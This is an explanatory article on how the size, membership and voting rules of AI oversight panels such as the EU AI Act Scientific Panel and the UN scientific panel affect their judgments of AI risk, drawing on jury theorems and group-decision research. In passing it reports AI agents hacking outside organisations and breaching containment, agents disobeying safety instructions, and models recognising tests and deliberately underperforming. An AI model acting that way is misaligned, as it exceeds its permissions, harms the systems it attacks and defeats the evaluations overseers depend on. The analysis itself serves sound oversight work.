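# How the size and makeup of an oversight body affect its judgment of AI risk

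## Which bodies judge AI risk, and what does it mean for them to judge well?

An AI oversight body, or panel, is a group appointed by a government, an international organisation or a company to assess the risks of artificial intelligence and to advise or decide what to do about them. Governments have long taken advice from committees of scientists, but the large public panels on AI are new. The United Nations General Assembly appointed one in February 2026, and the European Commission appointed two more that June.

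Whoever sets up such a body must decide how many members it has, who they are, and how many of them must agree before it publishes anything. These choices plausibly affect whether the body judges a risk correctly, and they may also push it towards statements so mild that no member objects. Hardly anyone has tested this on AI oversight bodies, so most of the evidence comes from probability theory, laboratory groups and committees in other fields. Some of that evidence applies to AI better than the rest.

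### The bodies in late 2026

| Body | Members | Selection | Term | Task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act Scientific Panel | 60 | The Commission picks independent experts, at most three nationals per country | 2 years, renewable | Advises on general-purpose models; can issue formal alerts |
| EU AI Act Advisory Forum | 174, plus 5 permanent bodies | The Commission picks from over 700 applicants in industry, academia and civil society | 2 years, renewable once | Gives opinions and recommendations on request |
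| UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | 40 | The Secretary-General proposes and the General Assembly appoints, at most two per nationality | 3 years | Writes annual reports and shorter briefs; prescribes no policy |
| Expert Advisory Panel of the International AI Safety Report | Representatives of 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD | By country or organisation | – | Gives the report's Chair technical feedback |

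The two European bodies exist because of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, and they do different jobs. The Scientific Panel, the technical body, advises the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models (large models with many uses, such as those behind chatbots). The European Commission says the panel's members serve in a personal capacity and mostly come from universities. Besides the limit of three nationals per country, every member state gets at least one expert, and at least 80% of the experts must come from the EU and its partner countries in the EFTA and EEA trade agreements, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). On the published list, 50 of the 60 do.

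The panel's strongest power is the "qualified alert", a formal warning that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level. An alert allows the Commission to demand documents from the developer, test the model and request changes. A body's decision rule is the share of members who must agree before it adopts a statement, and one body can have several such rules. On this panel, a simple majority can issue an alert, while a third of the members can authorise a request for a developer's documents.

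The AI Act's scientific panel, for example, held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about "loss of control", when people can no longer reliably direct or stop an AI system. The agenda also included how well humans can still monitor models, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its own successors. Days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described an EU investigation of the developers OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents (systems that plan and act towards a goal by themselves, using whatever tools they have) had hacked outside organisations. It was unclear whether the AI Act covers a model that escapes from its testing environment. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the panel contributed questions to the AI Office's information requests. The Office asked the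 companies for every instance in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had changed since. Contributing questions seems the right role for the panel, given that the companies held most of the facts.

The European Commission set up the Advisory Forum to bring in people from industry, academia and civil society, and the law requires a balance between commercial and non-commercial interests (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *The Advisory Forum*, 2026). Whether the Commission achieved that balance is disputed. *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum*, from ECNL, a European centre for non-profit law, counts only 36 registered non-profits among the 174 members. Five permanent members, including the EU's agency for fundamental rights (FRA, 2026), bring the total to 179 seats.

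The Forum splits into smaller groups for discussion, since 179 people are too many for a single one. The European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting* reports that at the meeting of 16 November, members joined breakout groups on either AI companions or AI agents and then reported back to the full session. The Forum's nominal size, the number of appointed members, is 174. Its working size, the number who take part in a given discussion or draft, was that afternoon the size of a breakout group. Research on group size should be compared with the working size, because the results of an experiment on groups of six may apply well to a breakout group but very little to the full Forum.

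Seats on the UN panel were by far the most competitive. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, the panel received over 2,600 applications from more than 140 countries for 40 places, or about 65 for each. The selection criteria were expertise first, then a spread of disciplines, regions and genders, with "due consideration" to government nominees. The General Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2. Desmarais, in *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm*, reported that the United States and Paraguay voted against it and that the American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. Two Americans nevertheless sit on the panel. The term runs from 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029, according to IISD, a research institute that follows UN affairs. The panel's remit excludes military uses of AI.

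A group of writers drafts the *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of research on general-purpose AI and its risks, under one Chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. In their update on safeguards, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) describe the Expert Advisory Panel as giving technical feedback only, while the Chair has ultimate responsibility for the text. Panel members can argue against a sentence, but it doesn't need their approval.

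These bodies also share people. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, co-chairs the UN panel and sits on the EU's Scientific Panel. Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf are on the UN panel and are senior advisers to the report. Fredrik Heintz is also a senior adviser to the report and sits on the EU panel. When two of these bodies agree, their agreement is weaker confirmation than it would be if they had no people in common.

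Companies have also had panels, usually smaller ones. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) gives the sizes of several. These figures are now historical, and what happened to the boards is at least as instructive as their sizes.

| Company board | Members | What it did, or what became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's Oversight Board | 22 | Makes binding decisions on content on Facebook and Instagram |
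| Microsoft's AETHER Committee | 20 | Advises the company's leadership on AI |
| Google's external advisory council (ATEAC) | 8 | Google closed it a week after announcing it |
| Axon's AI and Policing Technologies Ethics Board | 11 | Nine members resigned in 2022 |
| Axon's Ethics & Equity Advisory Council | 11 (US), 7 (UK) | Replaced the earlier Axon board, with a narrower brief |

Schuett and colleagues conclude that most boards have between 10 and 20 members, although their own figures fit that range only loosely. They suggest that a board should grow with its workload, since more members can take more cases, and they expect smaller boards to agree more easily. The reasoning is sensible, but they had no measure of which boards judged well. Size does not explain the two collapses. Google's council collapsed over who was on it, and Axon's board collapsed because the company, which makes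 police equipment, announced plans for drones armed with tasers without consulting the board first. Meta's board rules on posts and Axon's dealt with policing tools, so these boards are better described as similar to an AI-risk panel than as examples of one.

### A question for a panel

It is easier to see what a panel gets right or wrong in a specific case than in "AI risk" generally, so we will use one example throughout. A company is about to release a new model, and a panel must judge how likely it is that the model could carry out a damaging cyberattack unaided, then decide what to recommend.

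"Unaided" means a person may set the goal but gives no help after that. "Damaging" means the victim loses data or services in a way that costs serious money or endangers people. The panel can recommend an ordinary release, a release to vetted customers only, or a delay until the developer fixes whatever the panel is worried about.

The case is invented, but it is close to real events. Cyber risk was among the topics the EU panel began scoping on 23 November. In the summer of 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

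### Why AI risk is hard for a panel

The knowledge needed to judge AI risk is spread across different people. A penetration tester, whose job is breaking into networks with the owner's permission, knows how much real defences differ from the ones in a test. A specialist in evaluating models knows when to distrust a test score. Somebody who runs a hospital's computers knows what harm a day without them would do. None of them knows what the model did in the developer's unpublished trial runs. The Commission lists eight fields of expertise for its Scientific Panel, and the cyberattack question touches at least four of them: capability evaluation, cyber offence, misuse and technical safeguards.

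The knowledge gap between company insiders and outsiders is probably worse than the gap between specialties. The UN's *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), the panel's first, says that the companies under evaluation largely design the safety tests themselves, and that government experts mostly receive the test data that developers choose to share. Private firms produced 91% of the notable AI models of 2025. A panel can recruit a better cybersecurity expert, but recruitment won't give it access to a company's servers.

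The evidence a panel relies on also goes out of date quickly. According to the same report, scores on FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. Top scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a test designed to be hard for AI, rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. Once models score near the maximum, a panel can no longer use the test to tell a very capable model from a better one. The report also cites an estimate that the length of software tasks leading systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. If that pace held, task length would grow between 11-fold and 64-fold over a two-year term on the EU panel, and at least 35-fold over a three-year UN term. An EU panel member whom the Commission appointed for her knowledge of the models of June 2026 would be judging rather different models by the end of her term.

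In July 2026, the UN panel's report used laboratory results to illustrate the danger of agents that disobey safety instructions. Less than three months later, in September, the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) carried a statement from Bengio, as co-chair, that the conditions for loss of control had come together in a real system.

The last difficulty is that panels on AI risk don't get the quick, frequent feedback that weather forecasters do. A forecaster learns the next day whether it rained, and a few hundred forecasts show how accurate she is. Suppose one panel tends to answer 10% to questions like the cyberattack one, a rival panel tends to answer 30%, and none of the models turns out to have the ability. Each such result favours the first panel, but only by a ratio of 0.9 to 0.7, so it takes twelve in a row for the evidence to favour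 that panel by 20 to 1. If the panels answer 1% and 3% instead, it takes 147 such results in a row.

Nobody may ever learn whether a panel judged a risk correctly. If no attack comes, the model may have been harmless, the safeguards may have worked, or nobody may have tried to attack. A good warning can also prevent the attack that would have shown it was right. If the panel recommends a delay and the developer fixes the weakness, no attack follows and the panel seems to have overreacted.

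### What counts as judging well

Accuracy is how close a panel's judgments come to what turns out to be true. Forecasters often measure the accuracy of probabilities with the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over many questions. Lower scores are better. A panel that gives a 90% probability to something that then happens scores 0.01 on that question, while a panel that says 50% about everything always scores 0.25.

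People can also disagree about what turned out to be true. In its September brief, the UN panel treated the Hugging Face breach largely as a sign that training can give agents goals of their own. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, objected that the panel had turned a failure of company oversight into a technical mystery and had sidelined ordinary corporate liability. In its press release, the panel did name overlooked cybersecurity practices as the immediate lesson, but it called the training problem the graver concern. No further fact about the breach will settle which deserves more emphasis. A panel's accuracy is easiest to check on narrow questions, such as whether the model broke in, and hardest to check on the questions of cause and blame that governments most want answered.

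Informativeness is how much a statement narrows down what may be true or what should be done. A statement can be accurate without being informative. "The model may pose cybersecurity risks" is true whether the chance of a damaging attack is 2% or 80%. "Developers should take appropriate precautions" rules out almost nothing, because it leaves "appropriate" undefined.

A panel can sound cautious and still be judging well. Suppose the only evidence in the cyberattack case is ten test runs, and the model failed to complete the attack in all of them. A model that succeeds a quarter of the time would still fail ten times in a row in about one case out of eighteen. To say with the usual 95% confidence that the success rate is below 1%, the panel would need around 300 runs without a success. These figures also assume that the model performed as well as it could, and the UN panel warned in its July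 report that models may recognise a test and perform below their ability. With only ten runs, the evidence supports the statement "we cannot rule out that this model succeeds in a fair share of attempts", and a bolder statement in either direction would be more informative but less credible.

The September brief shows that a panel can be cautious and still make substantive claims. The panel declined to predict a severe loss of control, but it also declined to treat its own uncertainty as a sign that these systems will stay controllable, and it found that stopping this one incident gives no assurance about the next. The 40-member panel's press release said that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". Press releases tend to be more strongly worded than the documents behind them, but a large panel can evidently publish claims that people will want to dispute.

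A lowest-common-denominator recommendation is one that a panel has weakened until no member objects, leaving it weaker than most members think it should be. If the cyberattack panel had seven members, three might privately favour a delay, two might favour release to vetted customers, and two might let the release go ahead with some extra monitoring. All seven could sign "the developer should continue to monitor cyber risks", though five of them would think it nowhere near enough. A reader can't distinguish that sentence from honest caution without asking the members separately what they think. If none of them would go further than the joint text, the evidence was weak; if most would, the process of agreeing weakened the recommendation.

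A panel that recommends whether to release a model must also consider that its two possible errors can do different amounts of harm. A false alarm means delaying a harmless model, so the company loses revenue, its customers wait for a useful tool, and the next warning may get less attention. A missed danger means releasing a model that goes on to do damage. If *F* is the harm from a false alarm, *M* is the harm from a missed danger, and *p* is the probability that the model is dangerous, then releasing it has an expected harm of *p* × *M*. Delaying it has an expected harm of (1 − *p*) × *F*, provided the delay really does prevent the damage. Delay therefore has less expected harm whenever *p* is greater than *F* / (*F* + *M*). If a missed danger is nine times as harmful as a false alarm, the panel should recommend delay whenever the probability of danger is above 10%. If the two are equally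 harmful, it should recommend delay only when that probability is above 50%.

When the UN panel released its July report, the United Nations (2026) warned that governments that wait for clear evidence may get it only after the chance to act has gone. The American delegate who opposed the panel worried about stifling technologies on which economic competition will depend. Two members of the cyberattack panel could agree that the probability is 20% and still vote on opposite sides, because one is thinking about the harm of acting too late and the other about the harm of stifling useful technology. Further testing of the model would not settle their disagreement. If a panel publishes only the word "delay", readers can't tell whether its members thought an attack was likely or just thought it would be terrible.

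## Does adding members make a panel more accurate if they judge separately?

Suppose each member of the cyberattack panel reads the available evidence and votes, without discussing the case, on whether the model could carry out a damaging attack unaided. Adding members will make this panel more accurate if each member is more likely to be right than wrong and their mistakes are unrelated. Neither condition is safe to assume for AI risk. Where they fail, a larger panel may be hardly more accurate than a smaller one, and it can even be less accurate.

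The arguments on both sides are mostly mathematical, and the few experiments had nothing to do with AI oversight.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published the basic result in 1785. A group of *n* people votes on a question with two possible answers, one of which is correct. Condorcet assumed that the votes are independent, so that one member's mistake gives no clue about whether another member is mistaken too. He also assumed that every member has the same probability *q* of being right, that *q* is above one half, and that the group adopts the answer with more than half the votes. Orzechowski, Sienkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *When the crowd gets it wrong*, give the probability that the majority is right as

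*P* = Σ (*n* choose *k*) × *q*ᵏ × (1 − *q*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every *k* greater than *n*/2.

Here *k* is the number of members who are right, and "*n* choose *k*" is the number of ways to pick *k* members from *n*. If three members are each right 60% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432, because any one of the three could be wrong. The majority is therefore right with probability 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648, compared with 0.6 for one member alone.

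| Members | Majority right, if each member is right 60% of the time | Majority right, if each member is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 5 | 68% | 32% |
| 9 | 73% | 27% |
| 21 | 83% | 17% |
| 41 | 90% | 10% |
| 61 | 94% | 6% |

The table uses odd sizes to avoid ties, so 41 and 61 stand in for the UN panel's 40 members and the EU Scientific Panel's 60. At 175 members, about the size of the EU's Advisory Forum, the majority would be right more than 99% of the time, even though each member is right only slightly more often than a coin flip. The last column shows that if members are wrong more often than right, adding more of them makes the wrong answer nearly certain.

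No real committee of 175 is right 99% of the time on difficult questions, so at least one of the assumptions must be wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), one can read the conclusion that crowds are nearly infallible as an argument against its premises.

The assumption that all members are equally able is the easiest to doubt. If three specialists are each right 80% of the time, their majority verdict is right 90% of the time. Adding two generalists who are each right 55% of the time lowers that to 85%, even though both are better than chance. Whether this matters for a large panel depends on how quickly the candidates' ability falls as the appointing body works down its list. The UN had so many applicants for each seat that its fortieth choice may not have been much weaker than its ninth.

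A simple majority may also be the wrong threshold. Marshall, Kurvers and colleagues (2019) point out in *Quorums enable optimal pooling of independent judgements in biological systems* that Condorcet's theorem treats all errors alike, but real decision-makers can raise false alarms or miss dangers, and rarely do both at the same rate. A panel might have 60 members who are reluctant to raise false alarms, each voting for an alert 45% of the time when the model is dangerous and 10% of the time when it is harmless. A majority would back the alert in only about 18% of the dangerous cases. If a third of the votes were enough, the panel would catch about 97% of them and almost never raise a false alarm. Marshall and colleagues' rule is to set the threshold between the members' two rates of voting for an alert, here between 10% and 45%. The EU panel requires a third of the votes for document requests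 and a simple majority for alerts.

### A mix of easy and hard questions

A panel answers many questions over its life, including some that most experts will get wrong. This could happen when a model recognises a test and deliberately performs badly, because a competent reading of the results would then be wrong. In this section, a question is hard if most qualified people get it wrong, and easy if most get it right.

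Suppose 70% of questions are easy and each member answers them correctly 80% of the time, while the other 30% are hard and each member answers them correctly 40% of the time. Condorcet's formula can be applied to each kind separately, and the panel's overall accuracy is the average of the two results, weighted 70% to 30%.

| Members | Easy questions | Hard questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
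| 1 | 80% | 40% | 68.0% |
| 5 | 94% | 32% | 75.5% |
| 9 | 98% | 27% | 76.6% |
| 21 | 99.9% | 17% | 75.2% |
| 61 | nearly 100% | 6% | 71.7% |

The panel is most accurate with nine members. At that size it is right on 98% of the easy questions, so growing to 61 members can add only about 2 percentage points on those, while it lowers accuracy on the hard questions by 21 points. If the panel kept growing, its overall accuracy would fall towards 70%, the share of questions that are easy.

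Galesic, Barkoczi and Katsikopoulos (2015), in *Wisdom of Randomly Assembled Small Crowds*, gave the general condition under which a medium-sized panel is most accurate. Easy questions must be more common than hard ones, and members must beat chance on the easy questions by more than they fall short of it on the hard ones. This condition is slightly too broad, because it includes some cases where a single judge is best. For example, if members are right 99% of the time on easy questions and 40% on hard ones, and 60% of questions are easy, one member scores 75% and three members score 74%. Galesic (2017), in *Social learning strategies*, allows for this exception.

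A small panel can do better than a large one on hard questions because it is a noisier sample of the whole population of experts, so it can be right by luck when most experts are wrong, as the Santa Fe Institute, where Galesic works, explains. On these questions a nine-member panel is right 27% of the time, while a coin toss would be right 50% of the time. The small panel does better than a large one only because its accuracy is closer to chance. Anyone who could identify the hard questions in advance would do better to toss a coin, or better still, to find out why the experts are wrong, but nobody can reliably identify them.

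Galesic's slides give measured accuracies from four fields, and these accuracies fit the pattern, but the best panel size also depends on how common easy questions are. The last column below shows the best size if seven in ten questions are easy, as in the example.

| Field | Right on easy questions | Right on hard questions | Best size if 70% are easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election forecasts | 88% | 34% | 5 |
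| Medical diagnosis | 81% | 41% | 9 |
| Economic forecasts | 86% | 43% | 7 |
| General knowledge | 86% | 38% | 5 |

This agrees with Galesic's advice that, where surprising mistakes are possible, five to nine members can do as well as a larger team or better. But such figures depend on sorting the questions into easy and hard after people have answered them, based on how many got them right. When only a few people answered each question, some questions will be classed as hard through bad luck, and the hard questions will look more misleading than they were.

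The best size also depends heavily on the mix of easy and hard questions. In the worked example, it rises to 17 if only one question in ten is hard and falls to five if half are. The mix also affects how much accuracy a panel loses by being the wrong size. A panel of 61 scores within about a point of the best score when one question in ten is hard, but when half are hard it scores 53%, which is worse than a single member's 60%. Nobody knows the mix for AI risk, and feedback is so slow that the UN panel's members could serve their whole term without learning it.

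In the abstract of their full 2018 paper, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *What is optimal group size for solving hard problems?*, Galesic and colleagues specify that the members are drawn at random from a larger crowd. The EU and UN panels are hand-picked. If the selectors manage to pick people who see through misleading questions, those questions are no longer hard for that panel.

### When members rely on the same evidence

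Secret ballots stop members from copying each other, but they don't make the votes independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that people who never meet still tend to make the same mistakes if they read the same evidence, learned the same methods or share the same hypotheses. These correlated errors are hard to avoid when judging AI risk, because panels get most of their test data from the developers.

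Kao and Couzin (2014), in *Decision accuracy in complex environments is often maximized by small group sizes*, model this problem. Their examples are animal groups dealing with food patches and predators, but the mathematics also applies to committees. Each member can use one of two cues, or pieces of information that point to an answer. Everyone who uses the shared cue sees the same thing and votes the same way, while each member who uses the independent cue gets her own reading. A member uses the independent cue with probability *p*, and her reading is right with probability *r*. The group decides by simple majority.

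Large groups approach perfect accuracy only if *p* × *r* is more than one half, that is, if members with correct independent information make up a majority by themselves. If *p* × *r* is less than one half, a very large group is exactly as reliable as the shared cue.

In the cyberattack case, suppose the shared cue is the developer's evaluation report, which is right 70% of the time, and the independent cue is a member's own probing of the model, which is right two-thirds of the time. Suppose also that each member relies on her own probing with probability 0.6 and on the report with probability 0.4. When the report is right, she is right with probability 0.4 + 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.8. When the report is wrong, she is right only if she relies on her own probing and it is right, which has probability 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.4.

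The 80% and 40% are the same as before, and the report is right on 70% of questions, so every number in the easy-and-hard table applies here too. Accuracy peaks at nine members and then falls back towards 70%. In a large enough panel, the report determines every verdict even though most members ignore it, because the members who read it all vote the same way and the independent members are too divided to outvote them.

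In this model, the remedy is to get more members to rely on their own probing. If 80% did so instead of 60%, a panel of nine would be right about 83% of the time and a panel of 61 about 91%. Adding members improves accuracy in the model only when more than 75% of the panel probes independently.

Kao and Couzin calculated the share of all combinations of the model's settings in which large groups are the most accurate. It was 31% if members' tendency to favor one cue is unrelated to how reliable the cues are, 50% if members always choose the more reliable cue, and 0% if they choose between the two at random. These percentages count combinations of settings rather than committees, so they are poor evidence about how many real committees are too big. The case for a medium-sized group also depends on the model. In a second version, where a single cue becomes more or less reliable for everyone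 at once, the best group was usually either one individual or as many as possible.

Orzechowski and colleagues reproduced the pattern with machine-learning models instead of people. They trained some models on separate data and others on the same data, then had all of them vote. Accuracy sometimes peaked at a medium group size, but the researchers had tried more than a dozen datasets and presented two where the effect was large. The effect is therefore real, but it apparently doesn't occur in every case.

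People may rely on a shared source even when they have decent information of their own. *Do Larger Committees make Better Majority Decisions with Costly Expert Information?* (Newman, 2023) describes an experiment by Kawamura and Vlaseros in which each member of a seven-person group received a private clue and everybody saw the same expert opinion. The private clues were similar in quality to the expert opinion, and the group would have done best if some members had followed their own clues. Members followed the expert 97% of the time, so the group was about as accurate as the expert. An AI panel that defers as much to a developer's report would get hardly any benefit from its size.

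If every member relies on the same evidence, adding members can improve a panel's accuracy only up to a limit. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, proved that as such a jury grows, its chance of a correct verdict approaches the chance that the evidence isn't misleading. They argue that many expert panels are in this position. Their 2002 working paper gives the example of an innocent person's hair that the wind blows to the scene of a crime. Adding jurors makes the jury more likely to interpret the hair as an ideal observer would, which in this case means convicting the innocent person.

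The ten failed test runs in the cyberattack case could mislead in the same way, and sixty members would see the same ten failures as six. If a model succeeds a quarter of the time, ten more runs would cut the chance that it fails every run from one in 18 to about one in 315. But more runs would not help if the model recognises the test and holds back every time. The panel would then need a different kind of test.

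### Averaged estimates

A panel can also ask its members for numerical estimates, such as the probability of a successful attack, and publish the average. Shared errors make averages less accurate too, but adding equally good members doesn't make an average worse.

Let ρ (the Greek letter rho) be the correlation between the errors of any two members. It is 0 if one member's error gives no information about another's, and 1 if they always make the same error. If one member's error has variance σ², the average of *n* members has an error variance of σ² × (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) / *n*. An average of *m* fully independent members would have a variance of σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal and solving for *m* gives the effective number of members, the number of independent judges whose average would be as reliable as the panel's:

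effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

| Members | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| 9 | 9 | 5.0 | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| 60 | 60 | 8.7 | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| 174 | 174 | 9.5 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 10 | 3.3 | 2 |

With a correlation ρ of 0.3, nine members are equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones and sixty to about 3.2, so the other 51 add roughly half a member. The effective number can't exceed 1/ρ, or about 3.3 in this case, however many members join. Reducing ρ to 0.1 raises the nine-member panel from 2.6 to 5, which is more than any number of extra members could achieve at the old correlation. An appointing body with one seat to fill should therefore care a good deal about whether the candidate would make different mistakes from the other members.

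Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is as informative as a smaller number of independent ones. Morrison and Schmittlein (1991), in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have*, write that one more correlated expert usually adds "very little". The simple formula assumes that all members are equally good, that every pair has the same correlation, and that errors scatter around the truth. If every member underestimates the danger by ten percentage points, the average will too, however large the panel. The figure of 0.3 is only illustrative, and the real figure for AI experts depends on who they are and how they reason.

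The choice between averaging and voting can reverse the ranking of panel sizes. With the earlier mix of easy and hard questions, the panel could publish the share of members on each side instead of the winning answer. A reader could then treat that share as a probability and score it with the Brier score, where lower is better.

| What the panel publishes | Brier score, 9 members | Brier score, 61 members |
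|---|---|---|
| The majority's answer, as if certain | 0.234 | 0.283 |
| The share of members on each side | 0.156 | 0.139 |

A panel of nine does better than a panel of 61 if only the verdict is published. Both do far better when they publish how their members voted, and the larger panel then does better than the smaller one. On a hard question, a large panel that announces only "no" is wrong, but reporting that 40% of its members think the model could do it gives readers a useful warning. So the best size for a panel partly depends on what it will publish, and the case for keeping it small is strongest when readers will see only the verdict.

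Some panels may prefer the median, the middle estimate, because one extreme member can't move it far. Christian List and Franz Dietrich found that the median also becomes more reliable as a group grows, if its members are competent and independent. LMU's *How groups make good decisions* (2026) adds that in practice these conditions often hold only in part.

### Who does the reading?

Working through a model's evaluations takes time, and a member of a large panel has less reason to spend it. Her accuracy may therefore fall as the panel grows, contrary to the assumption so far that it doesn't depend on the panel's size.

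A panel member might be right 50% of the time if she guesses and 60% if she spends a week on the evidence. Suppose her colleagues are each right 60% of the time. Her vote changes the result only if the others split evenly, which happens about 23% of the time on a panel of nine and 3% of the time on a panel of 61. Her week of work therefore raises the small panel's accuracy by 2.3 percentage points and the large panel's by 0.3. If she cares about the verdict but has other work to do, she may well do the reading in the first case and skip it in the second. Her colleagues face the same choice, and if they all skip it, the panel's verdict will be no more accurate than a guess.

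Members of a larger panel may pay less attention, a problem economists call free-riding. In Mukhopadhaya's model (*Jury Size and the Free Rider Problem*, 2003), jurors have less incentive to pay attention as the jury grows, and a larger jury can make worse decisions. Guha (*Secret ballots and costly information gathering*, 2018) studied jurors who don't pool what they know, as on a panel whose members judge separately. She found that small juries work better if all jurors behave alike and inattentive jurors are as likely to be right as wrong.

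It is less clear how much a panel loses by being too large. Koriyama and Szentes (2009), in *A resurrection of the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, also found that the best committee has a limited size, but they proved that any larger committee still does better than one two members short of that size. If that held generally, a government unsure of the right number should choose a larger panel. The proof requires the value of each extra piece of information to fall quickly enough, and it fails when each member learns only a "yes" or "no". It also assumes that members want the same thing and make the best possible use of everything they have collectively learned, which they can't do if they vote without talking to each other.

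The size of the problem also depends on how much members can learn with a little effort. Koriyama and Szentes discuss a model by Martinelli in which members can inform themselves slightly with almost no effort. Everyone then does a little reading, and large committees still get the right answer. Koriyama and Szentes reply that becoming informed often takes a fixed amount of effort, as when a juror has to sit through a trial whether or not he listens. Technical evaluations of AI models seem closer to the trial, because someone who spends only ten minutes on a long report learns little from it.

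There is some evidence that people put in less effort in groups. *An Experimental Study of Team Size and Performance on a Complex Task* reports an experiment in which 47 teams of between one and 32 people worked on mapping a crisis, and people in teams put in less effort overall than people working alone. They were collaborating, though, so the result is only weak evidence about members who judge separately. Experts on a public panel also have reputations to protect and probably find the subject interesting, which the models leave out. Free-riding is most likely where others can't see a member's work, and a panel could counter it with little effort by asking each member for a short written reason along with the vote.

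### Does the theorem survive?

Mercier and Morin (2019), in *Majority rules*, object that results like Kao and Couzin's don't really contradict Condorcet. The small groups are probably more accurate because members rely on the same information, and Condorcet assumed that they don't. The same reply works for the mix of easy and hard questions. The theorem holds within each kind and fails only across the mix, because the hidden difficulty of a question raises or lowers every member's chance of being right together.

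Morton, Piovesan and Tyran (2019) studied majority voting among biased voters in an experiment and described a "dark side" in which groups choose worse than individuals. This is also consistent with Condorcet, since we would expect it from the 40% column in the first table.

A newer theorem, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives two conditions under which larger panels are at least as accurate as smaller ones. First, members need only be independent after accounting for everything that influences them all, such as shared evidence. Second, questions on which members are right 60% of the time must be at least as common as those on which they are right 40% of the time, and likewise for 70% and 30%, and so on. Even then, a huge panel will be wrong whenever the shared evidence misleads most of its members. The worked example breaks the second condition because it has many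 40% questions and no 60% questions.

The objection is correct, and the theorem still holds. But a government setting up a panel needs to know whether its own panel meets the theorem's conditions, and there is good reason to think that a panel judging AI risk often won't.

Suppose the cyberattack panel's members have all read the same few evaluations, which point to the right conclusion 70% of the time, and each member interprets them properly 80% of the time. One member alone would be right 62% of the time, while nine members would be right 69% of the time and 61 members 70%. The first eight additional members are worthwhile because members correct each other's misreadings, but the next 52 together add less than one percentage point. The panel would probably gain more from another evaluation, designed by people the developer did not choose, than from those 52 members.

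## Why do panels overlook what only one member knows?

So far the members of the cyberattack panel have judged the case without speaking to each other. Most real panels talk before they decide, which gives a member who knows something important the chance to tell the others. In experiments, however, groups often go over the facts that everybody knew beforehand. A fact that only one person knows may never come up, or may come up once and change nobody's mind.

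Psychologists have studied the problem since the 1980s, mostly with students as participants. Newer experiments have used Dutch board members and groups of language models. None of the experiments described here involved a panel on AI risk, so their results apply to such a panel only as far as its meetings resemble the discussions in the experiments.

### A test with a hidden answer

Suppose the panel has three members: a specialist in evaluating models, a penetration tester, and the head of IT at a hospital that has been trying out the new model. Between them, they know six facts.

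| Fact | Evaluation specialist | Penetration tester | Head of IT |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model failed all ten test runs of the attack | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| The developer's previous model has caused no known attack | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Customers are waiting for the new model | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| The testers stopped every run after one hour | ✓ | | |
| A break-in of this kind takes most of a day, however skilled the attacker | | ✓ | |
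| In the hospital's trial, the model worked unaided on one task for two days | | | ✓ |

The first three facts are shared information, which means every member knows them before the discussion. The other three are unshared, each known to only one member. An ordinary release looks reasonable based on the shared facts, and adding any one of the unshared facts doesn't change that. The evaluation specialist knows about the one-hour limit but has no reason to think an hour is too short. The penetration tester knows that the job takes most of a day and assumes the testers allowed for it. The head of IT has seen the model keep working for two days, but she knows that it failed the attack in all ten attempts.

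If the members put their facts together, they can see that the ten failures are almost worthless as evidence, because no attacker could have finished in an hour. They can also see that the model may well be able to keep working for a day. The panel should therefore recommend a delay until somebody has run the test for long enough.

Psychologists call this arrangement a hidden profile. The shared facts favour a wrong option, and members can identify the right one only by pooling the unshared facts. The researcher decides who gets which fact, so she knows the right answer. She can then compare groups where everyone gets all the facts with groups where the same facts are divided among the members.

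Garold Stasser and William Titus ran the classic experiment in 1985. When every member had all the information, 83% of groups chose the best option, but only 18% did when the information was divided, according to *Quality of group decisions by board members* (Coffeng, Van Steenbergen and colleagues, 2021). The paper also cites a later review that put the usual success rate with divided information between zero and 30%.

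*Twenty-five years of hidden profiles in group decision making*, a 2012 meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod, combined 65 such studies. Groups with divided information were eight times less likely to find the best option than fully informed groups. Groups that brought out more of their unshared facts tended to decide better, with a correlation of 0.56, which is large for this kind of research.

### Shared facts get more chances

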